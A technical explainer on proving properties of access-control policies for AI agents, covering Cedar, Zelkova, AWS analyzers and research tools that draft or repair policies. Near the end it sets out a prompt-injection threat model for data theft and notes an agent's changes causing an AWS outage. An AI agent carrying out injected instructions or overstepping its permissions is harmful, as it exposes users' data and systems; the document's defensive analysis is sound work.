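Suppose the shop keeps its $250 refund rule and its ban on refunds by trainees, and adds a tool called `cancel_order` for senior staff. Rather than permit that one tool, a developer gives senior staff every tool that works on orders:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action in [
    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___get_order",
    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___cancel_order",
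    AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___issue_refund"
  ],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") && principal.getTag("role") == "senior"
};
```

This rule doesn't include an amount, and the original refund rule still has the $250 figure. Each rule would pass the checks for faulty rules, because it can match some requests and has some effect.

To test the limit, let t be the tool, m the amount in dollars and s the role of the staff member using the agent. The gateway and the type of principal are the same in every rule, so the formulas can leave them out. The rules that could apply to a refund are:

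P₁ = (t = refund) ∧ (m ≤ 250)

P₂ = (s = senior) ∧ (t = get_order ∨ t = cancel_order ∨ t = refund)

F₁ = (t = refund) ∧ (s = trainee)

The policy allows a refund if:

A = (P₁ ∨ P₂) ∧ ¬F₁

The property is that nobody can make a refund above $250. Written as a policy, it allows every tool except a refund above that amount. The solver therefore looks for a request that the shop's policy allows and the property blocks:

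A ∧ (t = refund) ∧ (m > 250)

P₁ is false for any such request, because m can't be both at most 250 and more than 250. P₂ is true if the role is senior, and F₁ is then false. What remains is:

(t = refund) ∧ (s = senior) ∧ (m > 250)

A request can satisfy this, so the property fails. One counterexample is a $251 refund by an agent working for a senior staff member. The solver might also return a $9,000 refund, since it doesn't necessarily find the smallest amount.

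The developer could remove `issue_refund` from the new rule, but someone might make the same mistake again in another rule. A `forbid` is a more lasting repair:

```
forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
) when {
  context.input.amount > 250
};
```

This adds F₂ = (t = refund) ∧ (m > 250), and the policy becomes:

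A′ = (P₁ ∨ P₂) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂)

The solver now looks for a request that makes A′ ∧ (t = refund) ∧ (m > 250) true. The last two conditions together are F₂, and A′ requires F₂ to be false, so no request can satisfy the formula. This proves that the limit holds for every role and every amount. The proof doesn't depend on P₁ or P₂, so the shop can add any number of `permit` rules and the limit will still hold as long as the `forbid` stays.

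The developer should also check that the repair didn't block too much. The lower limit here is that senior staff can still make refunds of up to $250:

(t = refund) ∧ (s = senior) ∧ (m ≤ 250) ⇒ A′

This holds, because P₁ is true for each of these requests and both `forbid` rules are false.

Comparing the old policy with the new one would also have exposed the original mistake, without the developer having to write a property. The tool would have listed both `cancel_order` and `issue_refund` as actions for which the new policy was more permissive. The developer expected the change to `cancel_order` but would have had a reason to look into `issue_refund`.

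### When the amount is missing

The proof assumes that every refund request includes an amount. If the tool's description made the amount optional, a request without one could cause an error in the `forbid` condition. Cedar ignores a rule whose condition produces an error, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Ignoring a `permit` can only block a request, but here Cedar would ignore the `forbid`, so the rule for senior staff would allow a refund with no stated amount. The refund tool might then refund the whole order.

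Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use, would reject this `forbid` because it reads an optional value without first checking that the value is there. The developer might then put `context.input has amount &&` at the start of the condition. That satisfies the validator and leaves the gap open, because the `forbid` still doesn't match a request without an amount. Stating the exception instead closes it:

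```
unless {
  context.input has amount && context.input.amount <= 250
}
```

With this in place of the `when` clause, the rule blocks any refund that doesn't state an amount of $250 or less. The solver would not have found the gap if the property only ruled out amounts above $250, because a refund with no amount doesn't violate that property. The property has to require every refund to state an amount within the limit.

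A negative amount, such as a refund of minus $50, would also pass, because the solver has no built-in rule that refunds must be positive.

### Whether anyone needs a proof

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova and still encouraged the audience to adopt such tools.

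Kaushik's argument is a good one for the most common faults in cloud policies. Most of the excess permissions that Yeboah-Duako and Datta found came from wildcards, which anyone can find with a text search. The figures from Backes and colleagues also support the argument, since complicated patterns were rare in the policies they analyzed.

The shop could also have found the $251 refund without a solver, by testing each role with amounts of $249, $250 and $251. With three or four roles, that would take about a dozen tests. But each yes-or-no fact that the rules use doubles the number of combinations, so 20 such facts give more than a million.

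Tests also cover only the cases their author thinks to try. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) describes a policy for internet-connected devices that looks safe. A device may connect under any name except `private`, and it may subscribe only to the channel with the same name, so `/private` should be out of reach. But an attacker who controls a device can connect under the name `#`. The policy then lets the device subscribe to `/#`, and the messaging system treats `#` as a wildcard for every channel, including `/private`.

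A solver's guarantee covers only the behaviour that someone has put into the formula. Few testers would think of naming a device `#`, and a solver given only the policy wouldn't find the problem either, because `#` is an ordinary character in the policy. Ceragioli and colleagues' tool can find it because they also modelled how the messaging system handles the name.

The guarantee is most valuable where software acts on the answer without human review. S3 blocks access to a bucket based on Zelkova's answer, so a wrong answer either exposes data or locks out its users. Progent likewise relies on the solver alone when it skips approval for a narrower policy. If a simpler check missed one expansion of permissions in a thousand, an attacker could keep trying until one got through without the user being asked to approve it.

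The question would be easier to settle if AWS had published how many dangerous policies Zelkova caught that a good text search would have missed. Backes and colleagues report the tool's speed and how often AWS uses it, but not that number.

For agent rules in Cedar, the analysis tool is free and took a fraction of a second on the example applications. Writing the property to prove is harder. Kaushik also warned that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that Zelkova's method of comparing policies makes broad properties hard to write. The university needed an extra rule about every other action to say that people may read files only from its network. To prove that only the finance team can reach customer data, a company would first need a complete list of where it keeps that data.

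## Deciding what a policy should be checked against

The shop's developer could prove that no refund exceeds $250 only because someone had already chosen that limit. Most policies come with no such statement of what they should allow, and AWS concluded that its customers would not write one. Writing a property takes a lot of work, and checking it returns only a yes or no. Even a "yes" doesn't show that the property was the right one or that it was written correctly.

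### A company that wrote its own property

Stedi, which sells software components for storing and processing data, wanted to assure customers that its employees could never access their data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the analyzer the company built for this purpose on Z3, one of the solvers behind Zelkova.

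Stedi's employees use AWS only through roles. The analyzer goes through the roles in a customer's account and compares each with a test policy, such as permission to read and write any file in S3. It sorts the roles into three groups:

- **Allowed:** the role can do everything in the test policy.
- **Prohibited:** the role can do nothing in it.
- **Inconclusive:** mostly roles that can do some of it.

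In one test, Stedi expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones. The analyzer found those three, plus an inconclusive role that could read any file but not write to any.

If a Stedi employee could take on the role, reading alone would break the company's promise, and "inconclusive" would understate the problem. The promise rules out either reading or writing, but the test policy combined the two. A check only for roles that could do both would have missed this one. Stedi found it only because the analyzer also looks for partial overlap.

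The analyzer ignores conditions, and it ignores policies attached to resources. If a bucket's own policy shared its files with another company, the analyzer wouldn't detect it. Jeon and colleagues list both gaps as future work.

### Listing who has access

AWS took a different approach with IAM Access Analyzer, a service it launched in December 2019. The customer doesn't state a property. The service works out who has access and presents the answer as a short list of findings, and a person decides whether each one is intended. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, explain the method with a policy that has three rules:

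1. Allow requests from network A or network B.
2. Allow requests from organization 2.
3. Deny requests from network B unless they come from organization 1.

A network here is a customer's private network inside AWS, and an organization is a group of AWS accounts under one owner.

Someone who checked each rule separately would get the wrong idea. Rule 1 appears to admit everyone on network B, but rule 3 shuts out all of them except organization 1. Rule 2 appears to admit organization 2 from anywhere, but rule 3 blocks it on network B. The policy's real effect appears only when the rules are combined:

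| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The table has only nine cells because the policy names only two networks and two organizations. It treats every other network alike, so one row covers them all. A tool that listed requests one by one would have to cover a trillion possible account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible internet addresses.

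The policy allows five of the nine cells, but a reader doesn't need five findings, because "network A" describes the whole top row. The method therefore starts with the broadest description and narrows it only when necessary. At each step it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that fits the current description but none of the narrower ones.

1. It starts with "any network, any organization". A request that fits only this description comes from an unnamed network and an unnamed organization, and the policy denies it. The description is too broad.
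2. It then tries each name alone. "Network A" passes, because the policy allows an unnamed organization on network A. "Organization 2" passes too, because the policy allows it on an unnamed network. "Network B" and "organization 1" both fail.
3. One combination remains that neither accepted finding covers, which is network B with organization 1. The policy allows it.

After six questions, the customer sees three findings: network A, organization 2, and network B together with organization 1.

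The second finding is slightly too broad, because the policy denies organization 2 on network B. AWS accepted this because findings with exceptions are harder to read. The findings may include requests that the policy denies, but they never omit one that it allows, so a customer who approves all of them has approved everything the policy allows.

Access Analyzer shortens the list further by treating everyone in the customer's account or organization as trusted and reporting only access from outside. It repeats the analysis when a policy changes. Customers can archive findings about access they intended, so that new findings stand out.

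To test the method, Backes and colleagues took a random sample of 1,387 policies in use. They excluded 1,222 that had fewer than ten possible findings and measured the other 165. All but one took less than 0.43 seconds per finding. They did not test whether customers judge the findings correctly, and the method does not help customers who archive every finding without reading it.

Better evidence on that point comes from a newer tool, PolicySummarizer. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a musician whose policy allows everyone to read every file, then denies everything except certain songs and lyrics. The tool works out an exact pattern for the files that remain readable, and a language model rewrites the pattern in a simpler form. In a user study, people reviewed policy changes with and without the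 tool. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy rose from 39% with the raw policy to 93% with the tool.

The simpler pattern doesn't have to match the policy exactly. PolicySummarizer measures how similar the two are and uses the exact pattern if the score is below a threshold the user sets. The average score was 0.93 on 746 policies for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. A summary could pass the threshold and still leave out an important file, such as the payroll.

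### One definition of "public"

Someone still has to read the findings. For one common mistake, AWS wrote the property itself. S3 Block Public Access rejects any bucket policy that would make the bucket public, and AWS has turned it on for all new buckets since April 2023.

According to AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access*, the software decides whether a policy is public by inferring from it whom the customer trusts, then checking whether anyone else can get access. The number of people with access doesn't matter. A fact about the requester, such as their AWS account, counts as a sign of trust only if somebody owns and controls it. A first name like Andrew doesn't count because nobody controls who has it.

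This gives some surprising results. A policy that admits a whole organization isn't public, even if the organization has hundreds of thousands of users. But AWS also describes a policy that requires all of the following:

- The user's name is Alice.
- The user has the tag "finance".
- The user's account belongs to an organization, no matter which.
- The user has signed in with two-factor authentication.
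- The connection is encrypted.
- The request comes from the private address 10.20.30.40.

This policy allows public access, because a stranger could open an AWS account, create a user called Alice with the right tag, and set up a private network that uses that address. A single condition that a stranger couldn't meet would give more protection than six like these.

The software also has to read the rules together. A policy that allows everyone and then denies everyone outside one organization isn't public either.

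In *Block Public Access*, Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) call this property Trust Safety. Their tool removes the access a policy gives to trusted principals and examines what is left. Usually so little is left that the tool can approve the policy from its text without using a solver, which matters for a service that analyzes millions of policies a day.

The property works as a default because most companies never need a public bucket, but it is narrow. The Capital One intruder used a role that belonged to the bank, so the bank's buckets could have passed this check and the data would still have been exposed.

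### When the solver doesn't finish

S3 treats a bucket's policy as public when the solver times out, because wrongly calling it private could expose the bucket's data. This caution can cause problems for legitimate users, and not only in S3. AWS runs the same kind of check for internet-connected devices and warns that a timeout could lock the owner of a smart lock out of their home.

Even a change that doesn't alter a formula's meaning can cause a timeout. When AWS took formulas that its solvers could handle and shuffled their parts, cvc5 timed out on some of the shuffled formulas.

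Running several solvers in parallel makes a timeout less likely, but each additional solver is more software for AWS to maintain and trust. If a solver finds a request that violates a property, AWS can confirm the result by evaluating that request. AWS would need a proof to confirm a solver's report that no such request exists, and producing proofs may take too long for S3.

Over five years, the number of queries grew from about a thousand a day to a billion a day. Much of the growth came from removing the need for customers to request checks. Access Analyzer checks policies whenever they change, and periodically rechecks them all in case it missed a change.

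### Counting what a policy allows

Zelkova can show that one policy is more permissive than another, but not by how much. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) presents Quacky, a tool that counts the requests a policy allows. Quacky translates the policy into a formula, much as Zelkova does, then uses another program to count the formula's solutions. Wildcards would make the count infinite, so Quacky limits the length of names.

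The researchers applied it to simplified versions of the AWS Support policy from December 2021, when AWS accidentally included permission to read customers' files. They allowed names of up to 100 characters.

| Version | S3 actions | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

Removing the file-reading permission lowered the count by a fifth, while removing a harmless permission left it at 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵. To that extent, an administrator can use the count to find the right permission. But the paper describes the mistake as raising permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, while its figures show an increase of 25%. The corrected policy still allows more than 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original, because AWS kept the other 22 new actions. An administrator who relied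 on the count alone would worry about those actions before the file-reading permission.

The count is a poor measure of danger because it covers every name that could exist, so a bucket with three files contributes as much as one with three million. Quacky can restrict the count to real resources if the administrator supplies a list of them.

Counting works best when the administrator already knows the right answer. In another example, someone wanted to limit a bucket to a few users, and Quacky counted about 84 billion possible user IDs that the policy would admit. Without the one wildcard in the list, the policy admitted exactly two. Even here the large number is misleading, because the wildcard follows a role's ID, where AWS puts the name of each session, so all but two of the IDs are for sessions of a single role.

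### Repairing a policy

The number of requests a policy allows can also serve as a target. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) describes a tool that takes a policy, an upper bound on that number and a list of requests that must still work. The tool finds the broadest part of the policy and removes it. If that blocks any of the required requests, it looks for a pattern in their names and adds back access to whatever fits the pattern. It repeats this until the count is below the bound.

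In the paper's example, a program that collects logs can read everything in `backend/*`. The policy must allow requests for files including `backend/user44012/status.log` and `backend/admin3/status.log`. One possible repair allows `backend/user?????/status.log` and `backend/admin*/status.log`. The program can then read only status logs, including those of new users whose numbers have five digits.

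The researchers tried this on 43 policies from user forums, expressing the bound as a number of unknown characters in a name. The tool found patterns for all 43 policies with a bound of 80, but for only 29 (67%) with a bound of 30. For the other 14, it had to list the required requests one by one, and a policy written that way would block the next log file.

It's hard to see how an administrator would choose between 30 and 80. Thirty unknown characters already allow about 10⁷² different names. Eiers and colleagues suggest using the count from a similar policy that the administrator trusts, or lowering the bound step by step until the result looks right. Both methods still rely on a person's judgement of a policy as the specification.

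*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) checks a policy against examples instead of the bound. It starts from a faulty policy and a list of requests, each marked "must allow" or "must deny". A solver identifies the rules responsible for each wrong decision, a language model rewrites the policy, and the solver checks the new policy against the list. The tool makes up to five attempts.

They tested it on 282 faulty policies from an AWS forum. The table gives the share of policies that ended up handling every request on the list correctly.

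| Requests on the list | Model alone | Model told which rules were at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

Telling the model which rules were at fault clearly helped, but the table shows that repairs became less likely to succeed as the list of requests grew, even though a longer list is a better specification. The sharp drop at 50 requests may not hold for current models, because these results come from CodeLlama, a small and now very old model. The researchers also generated the requests artificially and reversed the expected answer for some of them, so the lists may require combinations that no administrator would want.

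A more lasting difficulty is that a list of example requests doesn't specify how a policy should handle other requests. In a separate test on similar requests that were not on the list, the repaired policies answered only 84.9% correctly.

### Several policies, one decision

Even a perfect specification of one policy may not determine who has access, because AWS often combines several policies in one decision. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in account 111 trying to read a file from a bucket called Photo in account 222.

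| Case | Photo's policy | Ace's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allows account 111 | None | Denied |
| B | None | Allows reading Photo | Denied |
| C | Allows account 111 | Allows reading Photo | Allowed |

In case C, AWS allows Ace's request even though Photo's policy, which names account 111 and doesn't mention Ace, doesn't allow it on its own. AWS allows the request because the bucket's owner has trusted the account, and the account has passed that trust on to Ace. A tool that analyzed the two policies separately and required both to allow the request would get this case wrong.

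The AWS analyzer handles this by putting two questions to Zelkova about Photo's policy, one with Ace as the principal and one with the account. Leaving out Deny rules, the decision is:

(Ace's policy allows Ace) ∧ (Photo's policy allows Ace ∨ Photo's policy allows account 111)

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with the engine that makes the real decisions. They generated about 1,500 tests that combined different types of policy and varied whether each one allowed the request, denied it explicitly or merely failed to allow it. The model and the engine agreed on every test. The tests did not vary the wording of individual policies, for which the model relies on Zelkova.

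The researchers wrote a third program from AWS's public documentation, and it missed two edge cases. One arose when a Deny rule applied to everyone except certain principals and one of those principals had a permissions boundary, a cap on what a role can do. AWS has since added a warning to the documentation. Before then, a customer who carefully wrote a specification from it could have been wrong about who had access.

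Amazon uses the analyzer to find every principal that can reach sensitive data such as payment and health records. Before changing company-wide limits, Amazon also uses it to check that the change won't open forbidden access or block access that an application needs. For both uses, someone must first identify which data is sensitive and which access is necessary.

The proof of the shop's $250 limit has a similar gap, because it covers only the Cedar policy. If another role can run the refund function directly, the limit doesn't apply to refunds made that way.

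### What would count as "public" for an agent

If so few companies wrote properties for their storage, few will write them for their agents. A built-in property like the one in S3 would therefore be valuable, but nobody has yet defined an equivalent of "public" that suits most agents.

AgentCore's deny-by-default rule is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't specify what a permit should never allow. For example, it doesn't prevent the shop's unconditional permit for `send_email`.

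Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) comes closer. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An attacker who wants to steal data through prompt injection needs three things: a way to get instructions to the agent, something worth taking and a way to get it out. An agent should therefore have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

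A solver could check part of this if someone had labelled the tools. For each user, it would test whether the policy allows calls that together cover all three labels. The shop's agent would fail this test with just two tools. `get_order` returns a customer's personal details, and perhaps a delivery note that the customer wrote, so it needs the first two labels. `send_email` needs the third.

Most useful office agents would probably fail in the same way. S3 can block public buckets by default because few customers want them, but a support agent needs to read messages, look up orders and reply. The rule would often lead to human approval, and people approve most of what they see.

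The labels are also hard to define. Block Public Access can rely on AWS's records of who controls an account, but there is no similar record of whether a piece of text is trustworthy. An email from a colleague may quote a stranger, and an order record may contain whatever the customer typed. Meta's rule also leaves developers to decide what is sensitive, and it puts a $5 refund in the same category as deleting a database.

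An agent that satisfies the rule can still do damage. If it takes untrusted input and can change things, an attacker can use it to obtain refunds without needing private data. If it has sensitive access and can change things, it can cause an outage without any attacker, as Kiro's changes to AWS Cost Explorer did. The rule targets prompt injection, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

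The ceiling in Parkinson and colleagues' scheme for elastic least privilege prohibits the same combination of three, so it depends on the same labels.

The Alice policy suggests another possible test, which is to disregard any condition that an attacker could meet. In an AgentCore request, an attacker can't forge the signed token that identifies the user, but may be able to influence the arguments through a customer's message. If the shop allowed refunds only when the stated reason was "damaged", an attacker could meet that condition by claiming the lamp arrived broken, much as a stranger could name a user Alice.

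A check built on this idea would flag the rule about reasons. It would also flag the shop's $250 rule, because an attacker can ask for $250 as easily as for $20. The shop may be willing to risk $250 on a false claim, but its policy doesn't record whether anyone decided this or just copied the number from an example.

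## Translating written instructions into permission rules

Most companies have already written down some of their rules in staff manuals, compliance documents or the instructions they give an agent. Language models can now turn these into policies. Software can check that the result is a working policy, but it can check whether the policy matches the instruction only after someone has decided what the instruction means.

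### How AgentCore drafts rules

When an administrator describes a rule to AgentCore in English, the service works in three stages, according to AWS:

1. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
2. Cedar's validator checks the draft against a schema, which is the vocabulary of tools and arguments that AWS generates from the gateway's tool list.
3. A solver looks for rules that never apply or always apply.

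If a draft fails, the model receives the error and tries again. The table gives a mistake that each check would catch.

| Mistake in the draft | How the software catches it |
|---|---|
| A missing bracket | The text doesn't parse |
| `context.input.total` when the tool's argument is `amount` | The name isn't in the schema |
| A refund for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum | The solver proves that no request can match |
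| A discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | The solver proves that every discount request matches |

AWS reports that this feedback makes the rules much more accurate, but gives no figure for how often they match what the administrator asked for. AgentCore rejects any policy in which the analysis finds a problem by default, but an administrator can switch this off, according to AWS's *CreatePolicy*.

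AWS has since extended the service to Dogwood, its language for rules about an agent's earlier calls. *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the software first splits a document into single rules and sets aside any that it can't enforce. An instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest contains nothing to test. An instruction to remove Social Security numbers from a note requires an edit, and a policy engine can only allow or deny. A ban on weekend transfers fails because Dogwood can't determine the day of the week. Translating these instructions anyway might produce a rule that passed every check but enforced something other than what was written.

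According to AWS's *list-policy-generation-assets*, the administrator receives each draft with the sentence it came from and a label for the result. A rule that allows everything is labeled `ALLOW_ALL`. There is no label for a rule that allows too much but not everything, so it would presumably be labeled `VALID`, which AWS defines as ready to use. The Dogwood guide warns that validation can't confirm what the author meant. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is less careful and claims that the checks ensure customers catch overly permissive policies.

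### A restriction that widens access

Suppose the shop has only its first two refund rules, the permit for amounts up to $250 and the ban on refunds by trainees. The manager adds a sentence: "Refunds may be issued only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC." A model could translate it like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SupportTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
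) when {
  context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("9h") &&
  context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("17h")
};
```

The rule parses, and every name in it is in the schema. It applies to some refunds and not to others, and no existing rule makes it redundant. But a `permit` can only widen access, so the shop now allows any refund that meets either the limit on the amount or the limit on the time:

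| Refund by an experienced employee | Before | After | What the manager wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 at noon | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $100 at midnight | Allowed | Allowed | Denied |
| $9,000 at noon | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The manager needed a `forbid` that blocks refunds outside those hours. The mistake is easy to make because a sentence containing "only" can reasonably be translated into either a `permit` or a `forbid`. In AWS's guide, a bank's instruction to allow refunds only during business hours, and only up to $2,500, becomes a `permit`. Those limits hold only if no other rule permits refunds.

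Comparing the old and new policies would expose this mistake, as it would have exposed the $251 refund, but only if someone read the report and knew the sentence was a restriction.

Models seem to make mistakes like this often when they write a policy in one attempt. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model wrote faulty Rego for 62.5% of the policies that should have denied something. In one typical fault, the model set `default allow := false` but added no rule that denied the action, so any other rule could still allow it. The model also dropped the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that had one.

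Tests of a rule's structure catch few errors in its meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that lets someone see a patient's medical identifier being translated into a rule that opens the patient's whole record. The developers of Text2NGAC, an earlier system, planted errors of this kind in correct policies and ran five structural tests, one of which checked that no rule both allowed and denied the same access. The tests caught only 9.2% of the planted errors.

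Sometimes the written instruction is ambiguous. AWS points out that "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account. A spending cap could count all the transfers an agent requests or only those that go through. InfoQ (2026) describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive before any has settled. A rule that adds up only completed transfers would count none of them and allow all three.

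### Agreeing on the meaning first

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a system that settles what the sentences mean before any model writes the policy. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves the meaning in small pieces:

1. AutoCedar splits the document into sentences and labels each one.
2. If the application has no schema, a model proposes one, a single type, attribute or action at a time. The reviewer approves or rejects each proposal.
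3. The model works out which requests each sentence concerns, and whether it opens a new way to get access or restricts the existing ways. If the document doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
4. The model writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar. Automatic checks reject a condition that is always true or never true. The reviewer then sees the condition in plain English beside its source sentence.
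5. Ordinary code combines the approved conditions into floors (what the policy must allow) and ceilings (the most that it may allow).
6. The model writes the policy, and a solver compares it with every floor and ceiling.

The paper's example is a musician who shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download any track, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The app denies everything the document doesn't mention.

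The word "also" already needs interpreting. It could give the producer a separate right to download, or it could mean that only a band member who is also the producer may do so. AutoCedar's model chose the first reading. With b for a band member, p for the producer and e for a track under embargo, the target for downloads is:

floor₁ = b ∧ ¬e

floor₂ = p ∧ ¬e

ceiling = floor₁ ∨ floor₂

The two floors together cover every request within the ceiling, so the policy has to allow exactly those requests. If the document had left a case open, that case would lie within the ceiling but outside the floors, and the policy could either allow or deny it.

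To show what happens when a check fails, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The solver returned a counterexample in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar passed it to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy. When a policy blocks something in a floor, the instruction is to loosen it. A plain "failed" wouldn't show the model which way to change the policy. The model can't change the target to make a policy pass. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar stops and returns no policy.

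Vatsa and colleagues concede that this last stage is not strictly necessary. The floors are already valid Cedar rules and, combined, would pass every check AutoCedar calculates. The model may produce something easier to read, such as a single embargo rule instead of one in each floor, but most of the protection comes from the target.

AutoCedar also records which sentence led to which rule. If the reviewer later changes one condition, AutoCedar sends only the corresponding sentence back to the model and keeps the other approvals.

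### The wrong kind of band member

All of these checks depend on the schema. Suppose the model had given each user a role, written as a piece of text, and the reviewer had approved that. The condition for band members would then be:

```
principal.role == "band member"
```

A bassist in another band also has the role "band member", so the bassist could download the album. AutoCedar would build floor₁ and the ceiling from this condition, and the finished policy would use it too. The solver would compare the role in the policy with the same role in the target and find no difference. It couldn't return the bassist as a counterexample, because a request in this schema contains a role but no band, so the bassist's request would be identical to one from the album's own drummer.

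A better schema connects each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members. The condition becomes:

```
resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

When Vatsa and colleagues ran the example with Claude Haiku 5.5, the model produced this version, but for the producer it wrote `principal.isProducer`, a yes-or-no fact about the user with no connection to the album. Anyone marked as a producer can therefore download the tracks, whichever album they produced, which is the same mistake as the bassist's role. Another model approved the condition, and the final policy passed all seven checks at the first attempt. Vatsa and colleagues use the condition to show how a reviewer could later correct a single sentence, and don't discuss it as an error.

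In AgentCore, the tools determine most of the terms that a permission rule can use. The shop's refund call doesn't identify the customer, so no rule can faithfully express "Refund only the order that the customer complained about" until a developer changes the tool.

### AutoCedar's results

The most direct test compared AutoCedar with simply asking a model to write the policy, using 200 written requirements that each had a reference policy. Both methods used GPT-6-Luna and received the same requirement and the same correct schema. The solver then checked whether each policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar's policy did in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) for direct generation.

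AutoCedar failed to finish three cases. In the other 19 failures, it produced a policy that passed all of its own checks but differed from the reference, because the approved target was wrong. These 19 were nearly one in ten of the policies that AutoCedar certified. Seventeen of them gave too much access, because a floor (a requirement that the policy allow certain access) covered something that the reference denied.

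Real documents are probably harder to translate. The requirements in this test were unusually explicit because a language model had rewritten precise specifications in English. The test also supplied a correct schema, which ruled out mistakes like the one about the bassist's role.

A second test also covered schemas, using requirements for three real or realistic systems. Vatsa and colleagues derived access requests from other researchers' annotations of the requirements documents and tried to express each request in the generated schema. If they could, they checked whether the policy correctly allowed or denied it.

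| System | Requests | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: correct | Direct: expressible | Direct: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM course registration | 67 | 58 | 58 | 47 | 42 |
| CyberChair, for conferences | 41 | 31 | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| iTrust, for health records | 208 | 181 | 179 | 189 | 51 |
| Total | 316 | 270 | 268 | 253 | 109 |

If requests that a schema cannot express count as failures, AutoCedar decided 85% of requests correctly and direct generation 34%. Most of that gap comes from iTrust, where direct generation wrote a schema with generic resources and broad actions that could express more requests but did not distinguish between them. On the other two systems, direct generation correctly decided 58 of the 64 requests it could express. AutoCedar's schemas lacked the vocabulary to express about one request in seven. Vatsa and colleagues attribute part of this to source sentences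 that describe workflows instead of permissions.

On a third set of 221 tasks, AutoCedar succeeded every time, at an average cost of under five cents each. But each task came with a finished schema and target, so the result shows only that a model with solver feedback can reach a target someone else has set. The success rate also depended on the kind of feedback. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 84 when it saw the target and had one attempt, 94 when it could retry with the solver's raw output, and all 100 when it could retry with AutoCedar's instructions to tighten or loosen the policy.

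Nobody has yet measured how well AutoCedar works when people do the reviewing. In a blind comparison, 14 participants preferred its policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 answers, but they judged finished excerpts and did not have to approve a target.

### A hospital agent that could hardly write

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates a policy for an agent that works with medical records. The benchmark it uses, MedAgentBench, has no safety policy of its own, so the policy comes from other researchers who wrote one for the benchmark. The policy has 88 rules, first drafted by GPT-5.2, and those researchers had already turned 23 of them into guardrails by hand.

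Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and its tool descriptions. Cedar's tools checked the syntax and schema, and looked for rules that contradicted one another or had no effect. A smaller model then judged whether the rules matched the text. Finally, the researchers replayed recorded runs of the agent and counted how many the new policy would have blocked.

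The table covers only the runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record.

| Tasks | Setup | Runs with a write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Ordinary | Typed tools | 84 | 79 (94%) |
| Ordinary | Typed tools and hand-written guardrails | 86 | 85 (99%) |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 34 | 34 (100%) |
| Adversarial | Typed tools | 33 | 33 (100%) |
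| Adversarial | Typed tools and hand-written guardrails | 32 | 32 (100%) |

Mondl and colleagues treat a higher block rate as better because, they argue, their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written ones. But the policy blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that included a write, in which nobody was trying to manipulate the agent. A single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100% in every row.

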